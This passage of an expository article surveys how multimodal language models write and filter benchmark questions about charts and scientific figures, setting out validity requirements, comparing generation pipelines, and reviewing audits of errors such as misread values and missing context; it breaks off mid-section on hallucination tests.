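# Generating and filtering benchmark questions about charts and figures with multimodal language models

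## What a generated test question is and what makes it valid

A multimodal model is a language model that accepts both images and text as input. Developers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with known answers, and report the share that each model gets right. Some benchmarks test how well models read charts and scientific figures. Short programs generated the first of these questions from templates, and people wrote many of the later ones. Since about 2024, multimodal models have written a growing share, usually together with the answers that count as correct. The practice extends well beyond charts. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 31.2% took at least some of their material from language models.

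### The parts of an item

Each item in a benchmark has an image I, a question q and an answer key a*, the answer that the benchmark counts as correct. A multiple-choice item also has a set of options O, which contains a* and several wrong options, called distractors. If an item has no options, the model under test writes a short answer, and a program or another language model compares that answer with a*. Some items also include extra text. For example, *VeriSciQA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a collection of questions about scientific figures built largely for training, supplies each figure's caption along with the question.

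A multiple-choice score can include correct guesses. A model that guesses among N options is right 1/N of the time, and if M models guess independently, the chance that at least one picks the correct answer is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^M. With four options and ten models, that chance is 94%. In *DatBench*, the DatologyAI Team (2026) removed the options from AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, and had models write their answers instead. Average accuracy fell from 77.56% to 40.53%.

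Now take an invented bar chart of yearly rainfall in four towns. It has a vertical axis in millimetres but no values printed on the bars. The true heights are Ashby 620 mm, Barton 480, Corley 910 and Denholm 700. A generator, meaning a model that writes the question, the key or the distractors, might propose these five items:

| Question | Key | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Which town had the most rain? | Corley | Valid |
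| How much rain fell in Barton? | 580 mm | Wrong key: the bar stands at 480 |
| What instrument measures rainfall? | A rain gauge | The image is not needed |
| Which town had roughly 660 mm? | Ashby | Ashby and Denholm fit equally well |
| Why was the Corley station moved? | Flooding at the old site | Only the source report has the answer |

Nobody can read Barton's bar to the exact millimetre, so the scorer has to decide how close an answer must be. The scoring rule in *Detecting and Understanding Ambiguity in Visualizations with Role-Playing Vision Language Model Interpretations* (2026) accepts numbers within 5% of the key. With a key of 480, it accepts answers from 456 to 504. With the faulty key of 580, the range is 551 to 609, so a model that reads the bar perfectly is still marked wrong.

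### How models came to write the questions

For the early datasets FigureQA, DVQA and PlotQA, a program drew each chart from a table of numbers and filled in a question template from the same table. The answers were therefore correct unless the program had a bug, and generating more questions took so little effort that PlotQA has 28.9 million of them. But the questions were too similar to one another. In 2024, Wang, Xia and colleagues took 174 questions from FigureQA, DVQA and a later dataset, ChartQA, kept the charts, and wrote new questions that departed from the templates. The accuracy of one open model, SPHINX V2, dropped from 63.2% to under 29%, while that of proprietary models barely changed.

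ChartQA (2022) had already switched to real charts, though from only four websites, with a mixture of handwritten and machine-generated questions. By early 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 90.5% on ChartQA but only 55.81% on its successor, *ChartQAPro*, which has 1,341 charts from 157 sources (Masry, Islam and colleagues, 2025). Wang and colleagues had meanwhile released another replacement, CharXiv, with 2,323 charts from scientific preprints.

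Before fully automatic pipelines became common, models were already supplying draft questions for CharXiv and ChartQAPro, two benchmarks usually considered human-written. The graduate students who wrote CharXiv's reasoning questions first looked at ten sample questions from GPT-4V, and could use one, change one or write their own. For ChartQAPro, annotators wrote seed questions, then had GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude generate five new question-answer pairs per chart from a seed. People then filtered and revised the results.

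Neither set is still useful for measuring frontier models. Sugiura, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *HakushoBench*, instructed annotators to write difficult questions about charts and tables in Japanese government reports, and Gemini 3 Pro still answered 93.9% of them correctly. Writing questions by hand that stay difficult for new models takes a lot of labor. For HakushoBench, 21 hired annotators wrote one question per image and a second person answered each question independently, which produced 2,053 items.

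*Beyond Single Plots* (Efat, Song and Tavanapong, 2026) presents a benchmark of figures that contain several charts. One graduate student wrote 520 question-answer pairs for it, while GPT-4.1 generated 4,308, counted before any checking. Models scored as much as 27.4% lower on the human-written questions, so the two kinds are not interchangeable.

Models can write questions cheaply and in large numbers, and they can keep a benchmark supplied with new ones. New questions matter because models train on huge amounts of web data, which may include a published benchmark, and a high score may then reflect memory. Shabtay, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) therefore designed *LiveXiv*, a benchmark that can be updated from recent scientific papers without human involvement. They acknowledge that their question generator, GPT-4o, sometimes invents content or writes questions that can be answered without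 the image. Li and colleagues describe a trade-off between ways of writing questions: templates give scale without variety, expert annotation gives correctness without scale, and models give scale and variety but make mistakes.

### Five requirements

Benchmark builders have stated many of the conditions that a question should meet. Sugiura and colleagues told their annotators that a question must be natural and well-posed, have a single unambiguous answer, and be unanswerable from its text alone. Wang and colleagues required a definite answer and ruled out questions that depend on captions or on advanced knowledge of the field. Together with the faults that Li and colleagues found in an earlier model-written set, these rules give five requirements. To state some of them exactly, let C(I, q) be the set of answers to question q that a careful reader of image I would accept, counting all numbers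 within the scoring tolerance as one answer.

An item's key must be grounded, meaning that the image supports it, so a* must belong to C(I, q). The Barton item fails because its key, 580, is not in C(I, q). Grounding depends on the image, not the actual weather. If the chart's designer drew Barton's bar at 480 by mistake when 530 mm fell, the grounded key is still 480.

The question must also be image-dependent, meaning that nobody can answer it reliably without the image. "What instrument measures rainfall?" has a correct key and only one sensible answer, but it doesn't test chart reading. A question can still be image-dependent if a blind guess sometimes succeeds, as it does a quarter of the time when picking the wettest of four towns, but not if background knowledge is enough to answer it. If the chart compared Bergen with Cairo, a model could name the wetter city from geography alone,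 so the same wording that works for Corley would fail.

A valid question has exactly one correct answer, a*. In multiple choice, this means that a* is the only member that C(I, q) and O share. Without options, a* must be the only member of C(I, q). Ashby and Denholm are both 40 mm from 660 mm, so if the answer key lists only Ashby, a model that answers "Denholm" is marked wrong even though it read the chart correctly. In multiple choice, the validity of such a question depends on the options. If they include Ashby but not Denholm, Ashby is the only correct choice.

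Fourth, an item must be self-contained, meaning that the test-taker can answer it without any document beyond what the benchmark supplies. The Corley question probably arose because the generator had the source report, while the test-taker has only the chart. Builders differ on how much outside knowledge a question may require. Sugiura and colleagues deliberately include questions that call for knowledge such as Japanese geography. A test-taker might fairly be expected to have that knowledge, but not to know a fact found only in one undisclosed report. Adding the relevant paragraph to the item would not make the Corley question a valid chart question, because the test-taker could then answer it from the paragraph without using the chart.

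Setting the answer key to "Not Applicable" makes an unanswerable question valid. In CharXiv, Wang and colleagues pair each chart with a deliberately unanswerable question that has this key. With the same key, the question about the Corley station would fairly test whether a model detects missing information.

Last, the item must test the intended skill. Bean and colleagues treat this under construct validity, the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for a claim about an ability. This requirement is the hardest of the five to check because it depends on what the benchmark's builders claim to measure, and an item can meet the other four and still fail this one. If the rainfall chart had "910" printed above Corley's bar, "Which town had the most rain?" would have the same correct answer, but a model could find it by comparing printed numbers and ignoring the bar heights. Masry and colleagues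 make this criticism of ChartQA, where printed values reduce the need for visual reasoning.

The wording of a question can similarly narrow the skill it tests. Efat and colleagues left pointers such as "first chart" out of their questions so that a model has to find the relevant chart before reading it. If a benchmark demands a rigid answer format, a model may read Corley's bar correctly and still fail because of the formatting.

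Li and colleagues report a stranger case. A paper's figure illustrated an embedding space, the internal map on which a model places similar images near one another. The generator treated the figure as an ordinary photograph and produced a question about its primary subject, with an elephant near water as the correct answer. The question can be answered from the image, but it doesn't test understanding of the figure.

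### Why a faulty item does different harm in a test

Several of the best-documented generation pipelines, including VeriSciQA's, produce training data, where faults have different consequences than in a benchmark. A model learns from many training examples together, so a few bad ones tend to do limited damage. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding answers that matched the key, and varied the share of wrong answers in the key. Accuracy on later tests fell by 1.5% when a tenth of the key was wrong and by 9.8% when all of it was. They regard this damage as serious. They also examined an earlier dataset that had made training look almost immune to errors, and found that at least 16% of its supposedly wrong answers were right.

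How many wrong training answers a model tolerates depends on the model and the subject. In Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Llama models on mathematics and Qwen models on graph puzzles deteriorated once half the training answers were wrong. Those experiments did not use images. In *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on image data, using a small multimodal model and a pool of 24 million samples. They had other models score each training question for how much it depended on the image and how well the image matched it, then removed the questions with low scores. The trained model did not improve. They attribute this to their particular scores and make no claim about better filters, but the result is a reason not to assume that a filter that improves a test will also improve training.

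In a test, a wrong answer key causes correct answers to be marked wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items have wrong keys. Model A reads every chart correctly and scores 950. Model B errs on 10 of the items with correct keys, makes the same misreading as the generator on 30 of the items with wrong keys, and answers the other 960 correctly. It scores 970, 20 more than Model A, because the test marks the 30 shared misreadings as correct.

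Something similar happens with real data. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) corrected wrong labels in ImageNet, a collection of photographs, and found that larger image classifiers reproduced its systematic errors more often than smaller ones did. Correcting the labels did not change the overall rankings, but they estimated that if the prevalence of mislabelled examples had risen by just 6%, the smaller of two related models would have scored higher on the corrected labels. A modest error rate therefore does not necessarily change a ranking, and its effect depends on whether the errors are random or of a kind that some models share.

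Wrong answer keys obscure results most when models score near the top of the scale. If good models score 95% and nobody knows whether the missing 5% comes from model mistakes or wrong keys, the test can no longer show which simple tasks the models still fail. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks to minimise errors and ambiguity. After these revisions, they found that leading models of the time still made mistakes on elementary-school word problems.

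The other faults shift scores in other directions. The rain-gauge question would probably do no harm as training text, because it teaches a true fact, but as a test item it gives a point to any model that knows the fact, including one that cannot process images. The 660 mm question has two good answers, so a model that gives either one is marked right or wrong by chance. The Corley question gives a point to any model that happens to guess the contents of an unseen report. Inflated and deflated items can offset each other in the average, so a plausible overall score is no evidence that the items are sound.

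## How models write questions and answers from charts and figures

The mistakes a model is likely to make depend on its input. A model given only the image can misread a bar and put the wrong value in the answer key. If it is given the paragraph discussing the chart, it can write a question that only the paragraph answers. A model given the underlying data can calculate an exact answer but write a question that requires more precision than anyone could read off the axis. Existing pipelines start from the image, the text that cites it, the data that produced it, or a description or map of evidence that people have written or checked.

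### From the image

The simplest method is to send the model one request per figure. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) used it for ArXivQA, a set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions about scientific figures, intended mainly as training data. They drew 35,000 images at random from a collection of figures in published papers and sent each to GPT-4V with the same prompt. The model returned questions, options, answers and a short rationale for each answer. A program then discarded any item that lacked options or a rationale. It checked only the format, so the answer key consists of GPT-4V's answers, which the program did not check for correctness.

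Four of the authors later answered 100 of the questions, 50 each, and matched the answer key 80.0% of the time. The best open model they tried scored 46.8% on a larger sample, and they took the gap as evidence that open models fail to understand scientific figures. But the 20% of human answers that didn't match the key could reflect human mistakes, errors in the key, or both. Li and colleagues, who built VeriSciQA, audited 100 ArXivQA items and found faults in 37.

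ArXivQA still worked as training data. It raised the accuracy of the open model Qwen-VL-Chat from 40.0% to 50.2% on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images. Most of the gain came from geometry, textbook and general image questions. On MathVista's questions about charts and plots, accuracy fell from 48.3% to 44.8%, which Li, Wang and colleagues attribute to the artificial charts in that part of the test. An overall gain like this is weak evidence that the individual answer keys are good enough for a benchmark.

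For LiveXiv, Shabtay and colleagues use a document parser to extract figures, tables and captions from recent papers. GPT-4o receives a figure with its caption and describes everything it can make out, including any numbers. In a second request, it receives the figure and the description it wrote, and writes several questions, each with one correct answer and three wrong ones. Automatic filters then remove questions that a model can answer without the image and questions whose answers a different model rejects.

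The description gives GPT-4o more detail to ask about, but it also commits the model to one reading of the figure before it writes any questions. If the description put Barton's bar at 580 mm when the true value is 480 mm, a question based on it would probably have 580 as its answer key. The distractors would then be other numbers close to 580, and one of them might be 480.

GPT-4o gets each table as both text and an image, so it can copy values instead of reading them from the image. The table prompts also call for arithmetic. In the benchmark's first version, 3,934 of about 8,900 table questions involve arithmetic, compared with 154 of about 7,300 figure questions.

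### From the text that cites the figure

Researchers know what the symbols in their figures mean and usually explain in the text what the figures show. The generator for SPIQA, another set of model-written questions about scientific figures, therefore receives the paragraphs that cite a figure. According to Li and colleagues, it also receives the figure itself, and no later step verifies its answers. The paragraphs supply missing context, but the model can still misread the image.

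In VeriSciQA, a text-only language model writes the question and correct answer without access to the figure. A program first searches each paper's source file for paragraphs that refer to the figure. The language model, DeepSeek-v3, breaks those paragraphs into single-sentence claims about what the figure shows. It then uses one claim, the caption and the paragraphs to write a question and its correct answer. After that, GPT-4o receives the figure, caption, question and answer, and adds three plausible wrong answers.

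Suppose the report containing the rainfall chart had this sentence: "Corley was the wettest town, with almost twice Barton's rainfall, in the year after flooding forced its station to move." The first of its three claims, that Corley was wettest, gives a valid question. So does the second, the comparison with Barton, since 910 is about 1.9 times 480. The third, about the station, gives the unanswerable Corley question from the earlier table. DeepSeek-v3 may decline to write a question when a claim is too vague or has no clear link to something visible, as it did when a claim was only that a figure showed "the workflow of self-supervision".

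DeepSeek-v3 extracted 680,877 claims from 44,345 papers and wrote 261,116 questions. Filters then compared each item with the text, the caption and finally the figure, and only 20,272 remained, equal to 3.0% of the number of claims and 7.8% of the number of questions.

Two rejected items show what can go wrong when the answer key comes from text. In one, a paragraph stated that a lower competition rate gave a lower critical mobility, but DeepSeek-v3 wrote the opposite as the key. The other asked how much more often a robot chose a Black man's face when told to select a "criminal block" than when told to select a "person block". The key, 10%, came from the text, but the chart's axis had gridlines only at 0%, 50% and 100%, so even a careful test-taker could not have used the chart to choose between 5% and 10%.

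Writing questions from text also changes what they are about. Authors tend to write about findings rather than axis labels, and 77% of VeriSciQA's questions are about relations, comparisons or combinations of several observations. A detail that the authors never discuss is unlikely to become a question, even if it is easy to see in the figure.

### From the data behind the chart

Some newer pipelines still start from the data behind a chart, as FigureQA and PlotQA did, but use language models to invent the data, vary the chart's design and write the questions.

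*SynthDocBench* (Verma, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 200 artificial reports, which average 51 pages and 17 charts each. Given a topic, the pipeline gathers relevant material, organises it into sections and chooses one of six page layouts. In 40% of cases it chooses the layout at random, so that a model can't associate a subject with a design. It then draws each chart with D3.js, a web graphics library, and at the same time creates a hidden record of the chart's type, axes, data points, colours and basic facts such as its maximum. The model under test receives only images of the finished pages.

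The question generator works from the hidden records and the report's text. It wrote 597 questions about reading a chart, 594 that combine a chart with text elsewhere in the report, and 597 that combine two to four pieces of evidence. According to the paper's appendix on quality control, a language model writes each answer, and if the answer is a single number, a program recomputes it from the stored data. If the two values differ by more than 5%, the pipeline corrects or drops the question. Verma and colleagues call the answers deterministic, meaning that the data alone determines them, but this process is less strict than that.

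This check would catch an answer key of 580 mm for Barton, which is 21% too high. It removed fewer than 2% of the chart-reading questions, so the generator apparently makes few numerical mistakes when it has the data. The check does not cover descriptions of trends or answers that combine several facts. Those go through simpler checks, such as whether the question refers to something in the stored data and whether the answer has at least six tokens (words or pieces of words).

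Two authors also reviewed 100 questions by hand and accepted 96. The authors removed the other four, which had ambiguous references that the document could not resolve. Nobody reviewed the remaining 1,700 or so questions. If 4% of those are also faulty, nearly 70 bad questions remain, though a sample of 100 is compatible with any rate from about 1% to 10%.

Recomputing an answer key from the data also does not check whether the drawn chart matches the data. One question asks how far a count falls between two neighbouring bars, and the key gives their values as 120 and 40. Gemini 3.1 Pro read them as 200 and 50, and Qwen3-VL-235B as about 175 and 50. Verma and colleagues classify such answers as visual hallucinations, and they may be right. But two of the stronger models made similar readings, both far from the key, so someone should check the rendered chart before blaming the models.

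A language model also writes the text around the charts, and that text can reveal the answers. GPT-4o answered 79.8% of the questions that combine several pieces of evidence when given only the extracted text, but 36.0% when given the page images. These questions mostly measure how well a model finds and reads text. On chart-reading questions, GPT-4o did better with the images (45.7%) than with the text (29.7%).

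Designers of an artificial report can vary one thing at a time. Verma and colleagues, for example, knew where every chart was, so they could compare accuracy on chart questions by chart position. Qwen3.5-VL-122B answered 82.0% of questions correctly for charts in the first third of a report and 63.5% for those in the middle third. In real documents, charts in the middle might also be denser or harder to find, which would make it difficult to tell whether position or these other differences explained the lower accuracy.

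It is less clear whether such results carry over to real documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro led Qwen3-VL-235B by 13.9 points, but Verma and colleagues warn that this may be because Gemini saw more charts in this web style during training. They also compared the ranking of six models with the same models' ranking on MMLongBench-Doc, a benchmark of real long documents, and found a rank correlation of 0.657. With only six models, a correlation this large could easily arise by chance.

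Two other pipelines, built mainly for training, give the generator the image together with the data. To build ECD, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote plotting functions for 29 chart types and had GPT-4o fill them with data, titles and labels (*Effective Training Data Synthesis for Improving MLLM Chart Understanding*). GPT-4o then varied the styling, for example by adding arrows, shading or zoomed-in panels, and rated the finished charts for clarity and coherence. The team kept the 10,535 of 16,829 charts that scored above the average.

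GPT-4o then received each chart with its code and data, wrote questions and answers, and rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. For the training data, Yang and colleagues kept only the answers rated 5, which removed 7.8% of them. They made the charts for a separate test set, ECDBench, the same way, but relied on human annotators instead of these ratings. The annotators inspected 1,596 charts that had passed the automatic image filter and discarded 372 of them, nearly a quarter, for serious visual problems. They also checked that the questions could be answered from the image and rewrote those that were trivial, inaccurate or meaningless.

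*ChartNet* starts from existing charts. A model writes Python code that reproduces a chart, and a language model then rewrites the code to produce a different chart type with slightly altered data. Pixtral Large, a multimodal model, writes a reasoning question from the new image, its code, its data table and a written summary. The prompt requires the question to be answerable from the image alone, and allows the model to use the other material only to refine and validate it.

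To answer a ChartNet reasoning question, the model plans a solution, describes the relevant parts of the chart, reasons step by step and gives a conclusion. It then condenses all this into a text description of the image, from which a text-only model, GPT-OSS, writes the final reasoning and answer. A number that was exact in the data table can change during these steps, so anyone building a test this way would need to check the final answers against the table again.

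### From human descriptions and evidence graphs

People can also describe the charts and have a model write questions from the descriptions. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) did this for SciFigBench, a benchmark of 250 line, bar and pie charts from scientific papers. Two trained annotators described each chart, and a third settled their disagreements. GPT-4o then used the descriptions to write four questions per chart with reference answers, covering counting, computation, comparison and patterns. Finally, annotators edited the results.

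A generator also needs an accurate description of a chart to reliably write deliberately misleading questions. One chart shows 14 factual errors for a system, but GPT-4o wrote a question that assumes about 20, to test whether the model being evaluated would object. Another question mentions a benchmark line that the chart does not contain.

*Sci-MMR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from single charts to the argument of a whole paper. It represents the argument as a graph whose points are figure panels and tables, observations drawn from them, facts from cited literature, and claims. An arrow from one point to another means that the first supports the second. For the rainfall report, an arrow would run from the chart to the observation that Corley's bar is the tallest, and another from that observation to a claim such as "Corley needs the largest storm drains".

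A language model drafts the graph for each paper. Experts then link each observation to the exact region of the figure that supports it, rewrite it as something directly visible, and verify the whole graph. The pipeline selects part of the graph that leads to one claim, and a language model writes a question that requires this claim without revealing it. The reference answer comes from the full graph and gives the observations, intermediate steps and conclusion in order. Automatic checks then remove questions that need too few reasoning steps and send weak ones back for revision, and experts review every question that passes.

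The 235 resulting tasks require much more than simple chart reading and average nine figure panels each. GPT-5.5 answered 67.7% of them correctly from the figures, but only 29.6% of the hardest group. Because the graph, unlike an ordinary answer key, records which observations an answer needs, Li, Yang and colleagues could also give the models those observations. Accuracy rose by 19.1 to 37.0 points, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in extracting evidence from the figures.

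The conclusion in such an answer key is less certain than the height of a bar. Experts can confirm that the observations are visible and that the reasoning supports the conclusion, but the conclusion is still the paper authors' interpretation. A model could use the same observations to support a different conclusion.

### What generation prompts demand

The prompt for LiveXiv's figure questions describes GPT-4o's task as "to fool a vision-language model". GPT-4o must write varied questions that such a model would answer incorrectly, with wrong options that differ only slightly from the correct one. It must include only questions whose answers it is confident about, and make sure that each has a single correct answer. The prompt does not exclude questions that general knowledge can answer, because a filter handles those. ChartNet's prompt excludes questions that need outside knowledge, yes/no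 questions and simple lookups.

A similar prompt for the rainfall chart might run as follows, in outline:

1. Here is a bar chart captioned "Yearly rainfall in four towns". Describe the axis, the unit and the approximate height of each bar.
2. Using the chart and your description, write five questions that require comparing or combining bars.
3. Do not ask anything that a reader could answer without the chart, or that requires the original report.
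4. The bars have no printed values, so do not ask for exact figures.
5. Give one correct answer and three wrong options for each question. Every wrong option must be plausible but clearly wrong to someone who reads the chart carefully.
6. Leave out any question if you are unsure of the answer.
7. Return the question, the answer and the wrong options in a fixed format.

Most of these instructions correspond to a requirement for a valid item, but including them in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them. A model may misread Barton's bar as 580 mm and be entirely confident in that reading. Asking for questions that multimodal models get wrong also conflicts with relying on a multimodal model for the answers. If GPT-4o sees only what the test-taker sees, its answers to questions that are hard for similar models are doubtful too. Giving the generator the data or an expert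 description eases this conflict, because it then has information that the test-taker has to work out.

Combining values makes small misreadings more serious. Suppose the question is how much more rain fell in Corley than in Ashby. The true difference is 910 − 620 = 290 mm. If the generator reads the bars as 930 and 600, both readings are within 5% of the true heights, but the difference becomes 330 mm, which is 14% too high. In general, if the two readings are off by e₁ and e₂ and the true difference is d, the relative error in the difference can be as large as (|e₁| + |e₂|)/|d|, which grows as the bars get closer in height.

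An answer key computed from the data is exactly 290, but a test-taker can still misread the bars by the same small amounts and answer 330. A scorer with a 5% tolerance would mark that wrong, since it accepts only answers from about 276 to 304. Multiple choice can solve this if the options are far enough apart, such as 190, 290, 390 and 490, because 330 is still closest to 290. LiveXiv requires wrong options that differ only slightly, which makes this fix less effective.

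### Realism, certainty, range and cost

| Starting material | Charts | Where the key comes from | Questions it favours | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Real | The generator's own reading | Whatever the prompt requests | ArXivQA: about three questions per request |
| Citing text | Real | Statements by the paper's authors | Findings and comparisons | VeriSciQA: about 81 model calls per question kept |
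| Chart data | Synthetic | Stored values, usually through a model | Exact values and controlled variations | SynthDocBench: people reviewed 100 of 1,788 questions |
| Human description or evidence graph | Real | Observations that people wrote or checked | Computation, false premises, long arguments | SciFigBench: about 26 minutes of human work per question |

Synthetic charts can be made to look more like real ones. Yang and colleagues measured the statistical distance between the images in several synthetic sets and those in CharXiv, which come from real papers, and found that ECD's were the closest. Because the comparison covers only the images, it does not show whether the data have the irregularities of real measurements or whether the questions resemble those a scientist would ask.

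Li and colleagues provide the best direct comparison of answer keys. They had graduate students rate 200 items from each of three training sets on a five-point scale. ArXivQA scored 3.96 for factual correctness, SPIQA 4.19 and VeriSciQA 4.49. This order is consistent with a benefit from the surrounding text, but VeriSciQA was also filtered, so the ratings do not isolate the effect of the starting material. SPIQA scored 4.52 and VeriSciQA 4.34 on whether an item could be answered without further context. Li and colleagues explain that some of their VeriSciQA questions still depend on details from the paragraph that are not in the figure or caption.

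Model calls are cheap enough to make even VeriSciQA's low yield practical. Its pipeline produced up to 1,200 finished questions a day, using about 59 calls to DeepSeek-v3, 13 to GPT-4o and 9 to o4-mini per question. Human work is harder to scale. Oamen and colleagues' annotators spent about 240 hours describing the 250 charts and another 200 hours editing the 1,000 questions. The descriptions were reused as the reference for grading the models' own descriptions and as source material for the misleading questions.

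## The errors found in generated questions

ArXivQA's answer key consists of GPT-4V's uncorrected answers, so the dataset shows the errors a multimodal model makes when nobody checks its output. Li and colleagues randomly sampled 100 of its items, found 37 faulty and sorted those into four types.

| Type of error | Items | Example | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The figure does not support the question or answer | 19 | At what relay activation probability is outage lowest in one scenario? | 0.6 |
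| The question mistakes what the figure is for | 7 | What is the primary subject of the image? | An elephant near water and a wall |
| The question needs no figure | 6 | What does "exponential moving average" refer to? | A smoothing technique for trends |
| The question needs context from the paper | 5 | Which emotion pair is least likely to co-occur? | Disgust and fear |

The relay item is about a chart of how often connections fail as relay stations become more active. GPT-4V's explanation is that a green line falls until about 0.6 and then levels off. Li and colleagues give this as an example of a misread chart, but the explanation sounds careful, and someone checking only the text would have no reason to doubt it. For the emotion item, GPT-4V's explanation is that the lightest square in a grid lies between disgust and fear. This supports the answer only if a light square means a rare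 combination, and Li and colleagues use the item as an example of a figure that readers cannot interpret without the paper.

The four types match four of the five requirements for a valid item: a grounded key, the intended skill, image dependence and self-containment. The audit has no type for the fifth, a single correct answer, so it either put questions with more than one correct answer under another type or counted them as sound. The four counts add up to 37, so an item with two faults is counted only once.

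With a sample of 100, the true error rate is uncertain by almost ten percentage points in either direction. Li and colleagues were also building a rival dataset and used the audit to argue for it. The 37% figure is for GPT-4V, a 2023 model that is now several generations old.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) had earlier reviewed 100 ArXivQA items from their own dataset and judged 79 good enough. They gave each item 0, 0.5 or 1 on six aspects and passed it if the total was at least 5. An item with a completely wrong answer could therefore pass if it got full marks on the other five aspects. Every item got full marks on one aspect, fair treatment of different groups of people. Agreement with the facts in the figure had the lowest average, 0.70, while the other five averaged above 0.90. The gap between 79 and 63 acceptable items therefore overstates how much the two reviews disagree about GPT-4V's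 accuracy.

### Errors that are easy to confuse

Li and colleagues count misread values and invented elements as the same type. In the rainfall chart, a key of 580 mm for Barton is a misread value, and changing it to the correct value, 480 mm, repairs the question. "How much rain fell in Easton?" would be about an invented element, because the chart has no such town. Its set of acceptable answers C(I, q) is empty, so no number can repair the item, although a key of "Not Applicable" could.

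A generator can also reverse a relationship without misreading a value or inventing anything. One item DeepSeek-v3 wrote for VeriSciQA is about a setting that controls how many layers a neural network uses. According to the source paper, lower settings make the network faster but somewhat less accurate. DeepSeek-v3 correctly wrote in the answer key that higher settings increase accuracy, but it also wrote that they reduce running time, which is backwards. Its input contained the correct sentence from the paper and no image.

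The "exponential moving average" and emotion items both involve knowledge from outside the figure. A test-taker who knows the term can answer the first without looking at the figure, so it isn't image-dependent. The second requires the figure but can't be answered from it alone, so it isn't self-contained. Li and colleagues' rating guidelines allow questions to assume general academic knowledge, such as what "accuracy" means, but not knowledge of a symbol or experimental setting that only the paper explains.

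A key can also be true but missing from the figure. The annotators for *Multimodal QUD* (2026), a set of 1,250 questions that GPT-4o wrote about figures in 56 papers, therefore rated whether each answer was correct separately from whether the figure was enough to answer the question. "Flooding at the old site" would get a high rating for correctness and a low one for answerability, because it is the true reason the Corley station moved but appears nowhere in the chart.

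Ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys both cause correct answers to be marked wrong, but a careful reader of the chart would accept the key to an ambiguous question and reject a wrong key. Correcting the key fixes the Barton item, but the 660 mm item is ambiguous and needs a different question or different options.

### Three borderline cases

One ArXivQA item asks what two experiments measure. The answer key gives "the yield normalized differential (Y_ND)", but GPT-4V's explanation cites only an axis labelled Y_ND. One annotator might accept the item because only one option matches the label. Another might suspect that GPT-4V made up the full name, and a third might object that only the paper can define the symbol. The item probably works as a test question, because a reader who finds the label will choose the right option even if the full name is wrong, but it could teach a model a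 false definition if used as training data.

The second case is an item that passed all of VeriSciQA's filters. It asks at what magnitude the number of observed stars turns down (magnitude is a brightness scale on which larger numbers mean fainter stars). The options are "greater than" 12, 14, 16 and 18, and the key is 16. But any number greater than 16 is also greater than 12 and 14, so three options are literally correct. Most test-takers would presumably choose the tightest one, 16. Even that answer is debatable, because according to the explanation stored with the item, the counts start to fall after about 15, but the turn-down is just beyond 16. It is hard to defend the item as having exactly one answer, and an annotator who takes 15 as the turning point could reasonably call the key wrong as well.

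Another published VeriSciQA item asks which threshold gives the best balance between precision (the share of a model's positive results that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that it finds). The listed answer is 0.4, where the two curves cross at about 0.7. But many researchers would choose the threshold with the highest F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. F1 is about 0.70 at the crossing. If precision were 0.6 and recall 0.9 at a threshold of 0.2, F1 would be 0.72 there, making 0.2 the better answer by that measure. Asking where precision equals recall would remove the ambiguity.

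Training reduces such disagreements but does not remove them. The graduate students who compared VeriSciQA with ArXivQA and SPIQA first studied examples and practised on 20 questions. Li and colleagues measured the students' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.71 for factual correctness and for dependence on the figure, 0.62 for whether a question matched the figure's purpose, and 0.60 for self-containment.

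Judgements about a question's purpose also depend on how the dataset will be used. Raters were instructed to mark down questions about marginal details even when the answer was right. That makes sense for a dataset meant to teach models what scientific figures convey, but a question about a minor data point can be a good one in a test of basic chart reading.

### Two proposed causes

Li and colleagues trace the errors to hallucination, in which a model describes something the image does not show, and to missing context. The generator is given the figure, and perhaps its caption, but not the paragraphs that define the symbols and explain the figure's point, so it falls back on general knowledge. This could explain the "exponential moving average" item, for which GPT-4V wrote a question asking for the definition of a familiar term, something it could do without understanding the figure.

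They blame hallucination for unsupported answers, and missing context for questions that can be answered without the figure or that require the paper. They attribute mistakes about a figure's purpose to both. Missing context explains the elephant item at least as well as hallucination does, since a paragraph about the embedding space would have indicated to GPT-4V that the image was not an ordinary photograph.

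The students' ratings give this explanation some support. VeriSciQA and SPIQA, the two sets written with the citing paragraphs, scored 4.35 and 4.34 out of 5 for matching the figure's purpose, compared with 4.06 for ArXivQA. Other differences between the sets may contribute to the gap, as with the ratings for factual correctness.

A generator that is given the paragraphs citing a figure may have information that the test-taker lacks. Li and colleagues examined 50 VeriSciQA items that a March 2025 version of DeepSeek-v3 had generated and the final filter had rejected. In 25, the question or answer did not match the figure. Another 16 needed information found only in the text, such as exact values or experimental settings, and the remaining nine were sound. Because the sample contained only rejected items, these proportions are not error rates for all the items DeepSeek-v3 generated.

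DeepSeek-v3 had added false details in most of the 25 mismatched items. In the others, the paper's own description of its figure was wrong. A better generator would copy these mistakes too, since they come from the paper rather than from hallucination or missing context.

### Whether stronger models still invent content

Replacing GPT-4V with a newer model would solve much of the problem only if newer models hallucinate less. Oamen and colleagues tested newer models on SciFigBench by blurring one label in each of 228 charts. Human annotators confirmed that the rest of the chart didn't reveal the label. The researchers then asked each model a question that depended on the label, without mentioning the blur, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the reply expressed uncertainty and whether it gave a specific answer.

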